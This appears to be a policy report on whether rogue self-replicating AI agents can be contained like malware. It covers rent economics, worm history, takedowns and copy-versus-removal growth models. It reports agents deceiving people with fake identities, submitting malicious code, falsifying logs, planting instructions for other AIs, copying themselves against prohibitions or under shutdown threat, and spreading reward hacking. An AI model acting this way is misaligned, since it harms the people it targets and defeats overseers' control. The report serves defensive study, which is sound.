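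Some research explores replication without copying the weights file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes tiny models that write out the program and training material needed to train a successor. Unlike exact copies of a file, these successors can vary, and evolution requires variation. The models have between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, far too few to run a useful agent. For now, this research has little bearing on how to deal with a rogue agent.

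### What each copy would have to earn

An agent that rents its computers must pay for them. Qwen3.5-122B runs on two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cloud providers rented out for $5 to $8 an hour for the pair, according to Air and colleagues in May 2026. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent for one copy is

730 × $5 = $3,650 to 730 × $8 = $5,840 a month.

This is the least that the copy must earn to pay for itself, before any spending on storage or on the accounts it uses.

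Installing a second copy costs very little, since the Palisade agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes for each replication. The main expense is the second copy's rent until it has an income. If that takes a month, the first copy must find another $3,650 to $5,840, for a total of $7,300 to $11,680 that month. Alternatively, it can save the money beforehand. A copy that earns 10% more than its own rent needs ten months to save one month's rent for another, and a copy that earns 50% more needs two. Once the second copy earns more than its own rent, it can save as well.

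The monthly cost of running a copy depends heavily on the model. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, an older chip that rented for $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy costs $730 to $1,460 a month. It was also more successful at copying itself than the larger Qwen3.5-122B. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*), about eight times as many as Qwen3.5-122B. If the hardware it needs grows in proportion, which is only a rough guide, a copy would cost $29,000 to $47,000 a month.

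Plenty of people earn the smaller sums by working online, but a rogue copy would have to compete with honest businesses that can rent the same chips and run the same model. Competition among those businesses will push the price of the model's work close to the cost of the chips, leaving the rogue copy little to save. It also has handicaps that they don't, such as being unable to open a bank account in its own name. Fraud and theft avoid this competition, so an agent that paid its own rent for long would quite likely be committing crimes. RepliBench gives some support to that worry. Models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, and they could send and receive cryptocurrency, which removes some of the need for a bank. These abilities are steps towards an income, but nobody has shown that they are enough to earn a month's rent.

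This arithmetic does not apply to an agent running on hijacked machines. Guan and colleagues emphasise that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victim supplies the computing power. An agent that can reliably break into machines therefore has little reason to look for paid work.

### Avoiding removal

The biggest gap in the evidence is how long a copy would survive once someone started looking for it. The Palisade servers had no security software, so nothing was trying to remove the copies. The Toronto team deliberately gave its worm no way to hide and did not tell it to cover its tracks, because better concealment would have made the research more useful to criminals.

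An AI agent copying itself would leave signs that defenders could look for. Copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes, and running it keeps expensive chips busy. Anyone who checked the haulage firm's server would notice this, but at a company that works with AI it might look like normal activity. Air and colleagues also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is a long time if each copy takes an hour to make. However, that median comes from attacks in which the intruders were usually trying to avoid notice.

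Zhou and Freeman do not expect a worm on small devices such as televisions and ovens to move fast. They estimate that it would take a few days to double the number of machines it had infected. But nobody could stop it by shutting off one central server, so getting rid of it completely would be difficult. Their tests also suggest that copies could improve without any change to the model. When small models left notes for the copies that came after them, success at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

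### Would an agent do this unasked?

The agents in the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic experiments were told to spread. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether agents would replicate without being told to. They put agents in charge of a service running on a cluster of machines, and more than half of the models copied themselves when the service came under pressure. In a related experiment, which Liu and colleagues summarise, larger models in the same family were more likely to replicate. However, some highly capable models never broke the rules, so ability alone did not determine whether a model replicated. A threat of shutdown could lead some agents to replicate even when the researchers had forbidden it.

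These results are less alarming than they sound. Adding copies is the normal way to help an overloaded service, and the agents copied themselves within a cluster they were already assigned to manage. An engineer might well have done the same. The cases where an agent ignored a prohibition are more worrying, because the agent could not have mistaken the copying for part of its job.

Other evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke a model. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it tried in 0.5% of trials. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

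### Has it happened in the wild?

By the end of 2025 there was no confirmed case of an agent leaving its operator's control and keeping itself running on the open internet, and none of the escapes that developers disclosed in 2026 was such a case. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests and training, but it doesn't cover open-weight models running on other people's machines, because no developer has their transcripts. One or two copies on rented servers could therefore run unnoticed if they paid their bills on time. A large population would be harder to miss, because victims would find copies on their machines.

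The first agent found paying its own running costs may have been launched deliberately rather than having escaped. Someone could give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and a server, and tell it to earn its rent and buy more servers with the profit. However much money it made, the agent would not be rogue while its operator could still stop it. Outside experts consulted about the Palisade work for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known kinds of hacking than about rogue agents.

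An agent can fund itself without having escaped. Before concluding that it has escaped, investigators need to establish who launched it, who holds the passwords to its wallet and servers, and whether that person can still shut it down.

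## What does comparing a rogue agent to malware get right?

A rogue agent on someone else's machine is software the owner does not want, whoever launched it. Security teams have been removing unwanted software since the 1980s, and the case for making a cybersecurity agency responsible for rogue agents rests largely on that experience.

The comparison with malware is strong. However capable an agent is, it consists of files on a disk and programs running on a chip. It will usually get onto a machine through a weakness that defenders already know about, such as a leaked password or an outdated program. Once there, it has to exchange data with other machines, which leaves traces that responders can follow to the other hosts. They can then cut the connections between hosts, delete the software and fix the weakness. They don't need to know what the software was trying to achieve, and they can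 remove a worm the same way whether it was written to steal bank details or as a prank.

Hugging Face's response to OpenAI's agents bears this out, since its staff acted against them before knowing whose they were.

An AI agent is in one respect easier to catch than a worm, because it needs much more to run. The 2003 worm SQL Slammer was a few hundred bytes long, a tiny fraction of the size of any useful model's weights. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a similar point in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026). A traditional botnet runs on other people's devices at little cost to whoever controls it, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and computing power. The developer of a commercial model can monitor it and cut it off, and somebody has to pay for the chips to run an open one. Lee called this "a clear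 leash we've never had on a botnet". He was talking about criminals' agents, but the same limits apply to a rogue one. They are weaker for an agent that breaks into machines with suitable chips, as the Toronto worm did, because the victims then pay for the computing power.

### From the Morris worm to Gootloader

Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released the first famous worm in November 1988. It infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours, according to *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. The internet was still small, and nobody was in charge of the response. Programmers at several universities worked out how the worm operated and shared fixes, but these spread slowly because many sites had disconnected as a precaution. Later that month DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had Carnegie Mellon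 University in Pittsburgh set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The team took reports of security problems and coordinated the experts who could fix them, but it had no power over anyone's machines. Many countries have since set up similar teams, and CISA and the NCSC do this work for their countries on a much larger scale.

Twenty years later the Conficker worm spread by exploiting a weakness in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. In January 2009 about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to a security firm's estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). Schwartz (2011) reported in *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* that some estimates put the worm's peak at 15 million computers.

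Conficker was hard to cut off because it had no fixed command server. Each day an infected machine generated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to reach them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of the names, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, formed a working group to do this. They registered many of the names first and directed them to their own servers, called sinkholes, which logged every machine that connected.

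The author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 country and other registries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. It made a few mistakes, and nearly a million machines received the new version, but it mostly kept the author from using the botnet. Its members considered this their greatest success. They saw not cleaning the infected machines as their greatest failure, although some doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic.

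*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured this failure using almost six years of sinkhole logs from the Conficker worm. Nearly a million machines were still infected long after Conficker's creators had abandoned it. Six countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how fast infections fell. Infection levels differed between countries mainly because of their level of computing development and how much unlicensed software people used.

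This is discouraging for anyone who expects a national agency to clean up after a rogue agent, since these programmes did much the same job. But Conficker was a weak test of them. Germany's centre opened in 2010, and its staff told the researchers that much of the country's response to the worm had come earlier. Some internet providers may also have seen little reason to bother customers about a botnet that could no longer do much. They would probably do more about an agent that was still breaking into systems.

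Governments now do more than they did in 1988 or 2009. On 12 November 2026 the American authorities announced that, with a court's permission, they had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Criminals used it to break into networks and sold the access to ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' files and demand money. At least 44 American victims had lost about $28.8 million, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The cleaned servers were a tiny share of the infected machines, but they included hacked websites of the kind that spread the malware. The authorities also seized domain names that the criminals used to control it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, worked with internet providers and national response teams to find and warn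 the owners of other infected machines.

The leaders of these efforts have changed over time. Volunteers from companies and universities led the fight against Conficker without any official sponsor, and the Department of Homeland Security later paid for a study of their effort. The volunteers had relied on personal contacts to alert the American government, and recommended a proper channel. Seventeen years after Conficker, OpenAI still used an inbox for tip-offs to tell a foreign government about a break-in.

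In the Gootloader case, the Justice Department and the FBI led and Shadowserver helped. Roles were less clearly divided in the takedown of Sality, a botnet running since 2003. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike carried out the main technical operation with officials, while American and European authorities seized domains. The department did not credit CISA. That fits the division of labour between the FBI and CISA, but it also means that CISA's experience with malware is not mainly in running takedowns.

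### Who holds the off switch?

Malware responders work through roughly five stages. They detect the problem, identify the software and where it is running, contain it to prevent further harm, remove it, and help the victims recover. For a rogue agent, who can carry out each stage depends on where the agent is hosted.

| Stage | Developer-hosted | Rented | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's monitors, or a victim | The cloud company, or a victim | Machine owners, security companies, or researchers watching network traffic |
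| Identify | The developer, from its logs | The cloud company, from the customer's account | Internet providers, which can match addresses to customers |
| Contain | The developer cuts the agent's internet access | The cloud company suspends the account | Police seize domains; internet providers block traffic |
| Remove | The developer shuts down the model | The cloud company deletes the rented machine | Each owner, or police with a court's permission |
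| Recover | Victims change passwords and repair systems | Victims do the same; the cloud company looks for related accounts | Owners update or replace their machines |
| Who holds the off switch | One developer | One or more cloud companies | As many owners as there are machines |

An agent hosted by its developer is the easiest kind to switch off, and the hard part is identifying it. In the Hugging Face case, an agency that heard from both Hugging Face and OpenAI might have made the connection sooner. Both companies would also have had to clean up, because shutting down the models at OpenAI would not have deleted the program they had left on Hugging Face's servers.

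A cloud company will probably learn that it is hosting a rogue agent only when a victim complains. The company would do better to suspend the machine than to delete it straight away, because the disk may show which model the agent was using, who launched it and whether it had rented machines elsewhere. If the agent has accounts at four cloud companies, all four would have to shut it down at about the same time to keep it from starting again.

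Some rented machines would hold only the software around the model and call a commercial model over the internet. The model's developer could then also stop the agent by blocking its requests, if it can tell which ones they are. Identifying them is harder when they come through a reseller using somebody else's account. The NCSC has found that attackers already buy access from illegal resellers.

Experience with malware is most useful for dealing with hijacked machines. Even counting infected machines is difficult. The Conficker sinkholes recorded 223 million different internet addresses in 2009, far more than any estimate of the number of infected computers, because many providers regularly give the same computer a new address. Asghari and colleagues warn that such counts can be wrong by a factor of ten within days. Only the internet provider can tell which customer was using an address at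 a given time.

A takedown can contain malware without touching the victims' machines. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against the control infrastructure of four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly hardware such as webcams and video recorders (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). This approach works less well if the machines have no central server. Sality's machines passed commands directly to one another, but CrowdStrike still disrupted them with a sinkhole designed for that arrangement.

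A copy of a rogue agent that held the model weights could keep running without contacting anyone. But in the Toronto worm, weaker machines depended on the few that could run the model. Against a worm like that, responders should probably start with the machines that have powerful chips. There are fewer of them, and their owners are more likely to be organisations with technical staff who can act on a warning.

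Police can sometimes go further and change the victims' machines. Russian military intelligence had taken over thousands of TP-Link routers around the world, including some in homes and small offices in more than 23 American states. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI sent the American routers commands that undid the Russian changes and closed off the way in. The owners did not know beforehand, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. They could reverse the FBI's changes by resetting their routers, and the FBI still wanted them to update or replace old devices.

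The FBI led this operation, while Microsoft, the telecoms company Lumen and a laboratory at MIT helped with technical work and testing. Testing was feasible because the routers came from one manufacturer. A rogue agent might be on a hundred servers, each set up differently, and a command that cleans one could break another.

Recovery takes the longest, because deleting the software doesn't fix the weakness that let it in. Asghari and colleagues found that some machines infected with Conficker were also part of another botnet, Gameover Zeus. If an owner only deletes a rogue agent, another copy can get in the same way.

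### Copying against removal

A simple model shows how fast the responders have to be. Let N be the number of copies of an agent running at some moment. Let r be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, on average, and let d be the fraction of copies that responders remove per day. The number then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (r − d) × N,

which gives N(t) = N(0) × e^((r − d)t) after t days. If r is larger than d, the number of copies doubles every 0.693/(r − d) days. If d is larger, the number halves every 0.693/(d − r) days.

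Suppose that each copy makes a new one every two days, so that r = 0.5 per day, and that responders remove copies at a rate of d = 0.3 per day. The number of copies doubles every 0.693/0.2, or about 3.5, days, so a hundred copies would become about 40,000 in a month. If the responders work twice as fast, so that d = 0.6, the number halves every 0.693/0.1, or about 7, days, and about five of the hundred remain after a month. To shrink the population, responders have to remove the average copy before it has replaced itself, which here means within two days, but they can take longer to catch some copies.

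If the agent keeps copying itself at r = 0.5 and copies are removed at d = 0.6, each day's delay in noticing it adds five days to the clean-up. A hundred copies that go unnoticed for ten days become nearly 15,000, and bringing the number back to a hundred would then take 50 days.

Real removal rates can be very low. Asghari and colleagues found that in the median country the number of Conficker machines fell by 37% a year, so it took about 18 months to halve. This roughly fits the other figures, since 15 million machines shrinking at that rate would leave a little over a million after five and a half years, though estimates of the peak are so uncertain that the match may be partly luck. At that rate of decline, a new worm would keep its numbers steady if each copy made one more every two years or so. Conficker was a dormant worm that few people hurried to remove, so this is close to a worst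 case. For a live intruder, a better guide may be the median time companies take to detect one, which is ten days. If removal followed at once, d would be about 0.07 per day, and an agent would spread if each copy made more than one new copy every two weeks.

At the other extreme, the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes, according to MalwareTech. No response could have kept up, and only owners who had already updated their machines were safe. AI agents spread much more slowly. The Palisade agents needed at least half an hour for each copy, even on easy targets. Zhou and Freeman's estimate for small devices, a doubling every few days, is close to the first example above.

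The model leaves out the supply of machines. If only K machines can host a copy, growth slows as the agent uses them up, and the equation becomes dN/dt = (r × (1 − N/K) − d) × N. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the number of copies levels off at 40% of K, assuming that the agent can return to machines that owners have cleaned. Prevention looks better here than in the simple equation, because each server that its owner updates is one fewer for the agent to find, which lowers both r and K. For a large AI model, K may already be small, since few machines on the public internet have the right chips. Both equations also treat r and d as constant, which would be wrong if the agent changed its methods when copies began to disappear.

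### What CISA and the NCSC have seen so far

The comparison with malware is much stronger if existing defences work against the ways AI agents break into systems, and CISA's view is that they do. Its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, covers tools such as Artex, Cairn and PentAGI, which use AI agents to carry out stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It found that they make intrusions faster and let attackers try more targets by more routes, but do not change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. It advised organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, install updates promptly, require more than a password, give accounts as few permissions as possible and divide up their networks,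 all of which would have been familiar advice ten years ago.

The people using these tools choose the targets, so the incidents are misuse and the agents are not rogue. The difference matters little for this comparison, because a server that an agent cannot get into is safe from that agent whether or not a criminal sent it. CISA's advice to watch for sudden bursts of activity and unusual outgoing traffic would also help an organisation notice a rogue agent.

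The NCSC reached the same conclusion a week earlier. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. It said ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The AI tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones may be quieter.

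Most attacks by AI agents in late 2026 use only known weaknesses, but that may change. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* reports that Amazon found Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several universities in Asia (Greig, 2026). OpenAI's most capable models can also find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. No one can install an update for a flaw that nobody has reported.

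The MalwareTech essay, published in September, argues that an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to do several more things on a machine the defender controls before causing serious damage. Defenders can block or detect those steps. For example, an intruder often looks for stored passwords that open other machines, and Windows has features that put those passwords out of reach. The essay's claim that AI attacks are extremely rare has been out of date since the alerts of November. It also points out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over an undefended test network in only three of ten attempts, at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and that criminals could hire people for less. That is no longer very reassuring, because the NCSC found that attackers are running cheap open models at scale.

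Several former officials agree that established methods can manage rogue agents. Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA, told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour. He accepts that this sacrifices some capability and speed, which he regards as a familiar trade-off in security. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves out and run in the wild, because they need specialised machines found almost only in data centres.

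Tait is probably right that this rules out a copy of such a model on a hacked office server, but it does not rule out one on rented machines in a data centre. It also does not apply to smaller open models, which agents have already installed on single servers in experiments.

The sharpest disagreement is over scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Ciaran Martin replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would work, persist or escape the police. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover to be practical. Others thought that agents could do serious damage without a takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the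 security company Doppel argued that they could cause billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. The history of malware supports both the doubts about a takeover and the concern about damage. WannaCry did not take over the internet, but it reached at least 3 million computers and is still spreading.

Both agencies agree that attacks have become faster, and this affects what the agencies can do. Greig reported that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. In 2025 the average criminal intruder took 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another or to gain greater privileges, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike figures cited by MalwareTech. In early December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability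 demands a response* (2026) went further than the agency's earlier advice and warned that the progress of the leading models changes how every organisation should calculate its risk.

A national agency cannot answer a call, understand the problem and send help in 29 minutes, so the first response has to come from the organisation under attack. In many organisations, the security staff who see the alarm have to ask someone else before they disconnect anything. CISA therefore wants organisations to decide who may isolate a system, and to test the procedure, before an attack.

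## What does the comparison miss when the software pursues a goal?

A worm repeats the steps its author wrote. If a defender blocks one of them, the worm fails there on every machine until a person rewrites it. An AI agent starts from a task and works out the steps as it goes, so it may respond to a blocked step by trying another. This weakens the comparison with malware in several ways, some of which showed up in the incidents of 2026 while others are still predictions.

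The fullest evidence comes from the British test of late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise attacks, and ran seven models on them 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so none had to escape, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

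Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. While trying to solve its exercise, the agent submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It looked up the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer. In response, the agent tried to hide what it had done and attacked Demir's credibility from a second account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer refused the change.

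AISI found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI describes abuse of GitHub accounts rather than a break-in at GitHub itself.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Martin was discussing this case when he complained that neither "rogue" nor "autonomous" fits. "Rogue" is not quite accurate, because the agent was trying to complete a task that people had set. "Autonomous" isn't either, since an agent that only carries out its instructions is hardly choosing for itself. Yet this agent hid some of what it did and took steps its operators would never have wanted, which he grants is a kind of autonomy. He admits that he has no better word.

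Separating the agent's aim from its actions removes much of the difficulty. The institute chose the aim but did not authorise fake identities or malicious code, so the agent was rogue in the sense of acting without authority. The comparison with malware can fail even if the agent has no desires of its own. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the exercise, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* likewise attributes the attack on Hugging Face to the "dogged pursuit of a narrow evaluation task".

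Martin worries that words like "rogue" can suggest that nobody is responsible. He compares agents to badly behaved small children, whose parents have to answer for them. He also borrows a principle from Jack Watling, who studies warfare at RUSI, that a commander who sends a swarm of robots into a building is as responsible for the deaths as one who bombs it. Governments have already reasoned this way about malware. In 2017 North Korea's WannaCry hit British hospitals and Russia's NotPetya closed a chocolate factory in Tasmania. Neither state probably meant to do so, but Western governments blamed them anyway.

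The principle establishes who is responsible for the British agent, and the institute accepted it without argument. It is less useful when nobody knows who launched an agent, and it does nothing to stop the agent in the meantime.

### Changing methods when blocked

Security software has traditionally recognised malware by its signature, a fixed pattern such as a file's fingerprint or a command server's address. This works because copies of a worm are much alike. Malware authors do change their programs, as Conficker's did, but a person has to write each new version and deliver it to the infected machines, which gives defenders some time to prepare. A rogue agent could change its methods on each machine separately, without sending out a new version that defenders could intercept.

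*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how this works in ransomware attacks. When an action fails, the agent picks another way to explore the network, gain privileges or take data out. The security company Halcyon has therefore begun to use "variant" to mean a different sequence of actions instead of a different file. Defenders have to spot the pattern of trying and adjusting and interrupt it before the agent spreads, but how to do that early in an attack is still an open problem.

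In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company had tightened access to its package server and restarted the tests. The British agent also kept looking for routes, partly because AISI had worded the task wrongly in a number of runs, so that success appeared to require going beyond the exercise. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

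The weights are the one part of a self-copying agent that stays the same from copy to copy. An exact copy of a published model has the same fingerprint on every machine, and the file is very large. But every legitimate user of that model has the same file, so finding it on a server proves little. Even a slight change to the weights also alters the fingerprint. A search for the file would be most useful on machines that should not be running a large model.

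### Hiding and misleading

Ordinary malware also hides, for example by deleting logs or giving its files innocent names, but its author chose those tricks in advance. AISI found that when someone publicly challenged the British agent's code, the agent responded by editing its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity to carry on. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of the records of their own commands.

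Investigators therefore need logs the agent could not have reached, such as a network provider's, and they should check any explanation the agent gives. It is harder to say how far the agent meant to deceive. The institute describes the evidence as mixed and cannot yet tell when the agent understood that the people were real, or how far it took the events for a fictional exercise. Although the agent's intent makes no difference to someone reading the edited messages, it matters a great deal for predicting what such a model will do next.

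### Persuading and paying people

The same agent sent messages and files to real people through an online file-transfer service, trying to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also planted instructions in places where it reasoned other AI systems might pick them up.

Phishing emails have tricked people into running malware for decades, and criminals increasingly use AI to write them. It is new for an agent to choose a particular person, research them and keep pressuring them under several names when nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Two people's caution prevented the worst. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment built for handling suspicious code. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier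 that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

A rogue agent might pay people to help it, but this is still a prediction. None of the 2026 disclosures describes it, though models can already handle cryptocurrency in tests. A paid helper could rent a server in their own name, or start a new copy of the agent after a cloud company deleted the old one. The usual malware clean-up would miss this because the helper's computer might not be infected.

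### Nobody to arrest

When the FBI pursues a botnet, it pursues the people who run it too. Every agent in the 2026 incidents had an operator, usually a large company that was easy to contact, so an agent without an operator also remains a prediction. Uncertainty about whether an agent has an operator could cause trouble well before such an agent exists.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers, responding to a simulated cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue agent, they wanted to cooperate quickly with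 China to lock down networks. They could not see how to do both, so they put fast attribution near the top of their list of needs.

In the second half, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world, but they still did not know what the agents were trying to achieve or how to communicate with them. The players agreed on some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have reached and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. RAND's researchers invented the agents' behaviour, so the exercises are evidence about how people might respond, not about AI. That evidence is rough, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

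Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that it might be possible to deter a highly capable agent directly. If infrastructure were robust and governments had credible plans for shutting parts of it down, an agent planning to escape human control would be less sure of succeeding. This presumes that the agent plans far ahead and estimates its chances. The agents of 2026 did not obviously do either, and public exposure led the British one to consider a new identity. Threatening the people who launch and test an agent seems much more likely to work, if there are such people.

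### A fault that no patch repairs

Software updates can keep an agent out of a server just as they keep out a worm, but they don't change the agent's readiness to look for another route. That readiness comes from training and is spread across billions of weights, so engineers can't remove it by correcting a faulty line of code.

The developer can train the model further or surround it with filters and monitors. Retraining takes time, and testers cannot try every situation the new version will meet. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot apply either remedy to the copies that other people have already downloaded.

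A plain instruction seems to be the closest equivalent to a quick patch. The institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Such an instruction might have helped, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that an agent can quickly start breaking explicit rules once it sees another agent break them.

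### Spread without copying

Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents each had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests for the code was faulty, so correct code always failed. The agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code that merely returned the expected answers, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish honestly.

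Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted and see whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been marked as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

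The behaviour could also spread between agents. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Over three rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings.

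Unlike a worm, the cheating spread without any file moving from one agent to another. Every agent was running on a machine where it belonged, and a malware scan would have found nothing. Deleting the first cheater would have left its example in the record for the others to read. Something similar happened outside the experiment. OpenAI's agents swapped methods and passwords on their message board. One of the British agents left public notes on GitHub in which it offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Responders to such a case have to remove both the shared notes and the agents, preferably starting with the notes.

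None of this shows that rogue agents can recruit honest ones. Cheating on a programming test is very different from breaking into a company, and the agents could cheat without leaving their assigned work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Some of the copying may also have been ordinary learning, because the cheat showed the agents the only code that passed. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

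The habit also wore off easily. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. But when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. The cheating seems to depend mostly on what an agent has recently read. If so, erasing the record might stop it, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

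### Removal against adaptation

The simple model of copying against removal holds the responders' success rate constant, but that rate could change if the agent changes its methods. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these rates for a rogue agent that responders are trying to remove.

Suppose that there are 1,000 copies, that each makes r = 0.5 new copies a day, and that responders remove copies at a rate of d = 0.6 a day. After ten days the number is

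1,000 × e^((0.5 − 0.6) × 10) = 1,000 × e^(−1) ≈ 368.

The copies then find a way round whatever was catching them, and d falls to 0.3. Ten days later there are

368 × e^((0.5 − 0.3) × 10) = 368 × e^2 ≈ 2,700.

If the original method had kept working, there would now be about 135 copies. If responders find a new method that brings d back up to 0.6, they will need 20 days to return to 368, because the population shrinks at 0.1 a day when their method works and grows at 0.2 a day when it doesn't. At these rates, their methods must work for more than two days out of every three for the population to shrink overall. Getting from 1,000 copies to one would take about 69 days of uninterrupted success.

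Changing methods may slow the agent's spread, though, because a copy that keeps quiet to avoid notice will probably break into fewer machines. If r had fallen to 0.25 when d fell to 0.3, the number of copies would have kept shrinking, to about 223 on the twentieth day. It therefore matters how much speed an agent has to give up to hide, and no published experiment measures this.

Rogue agents could also increase in number by recruiting existing agents, without copying themselves. If each one also recruited c = 0.2 ordinary agents a day, the growth rate in the first phase would be 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6, or 0.1 a day. The total would double about every week, even while responders deleted the software faster than it copied itself. The supply of agents that read the same notes would eventually run out.

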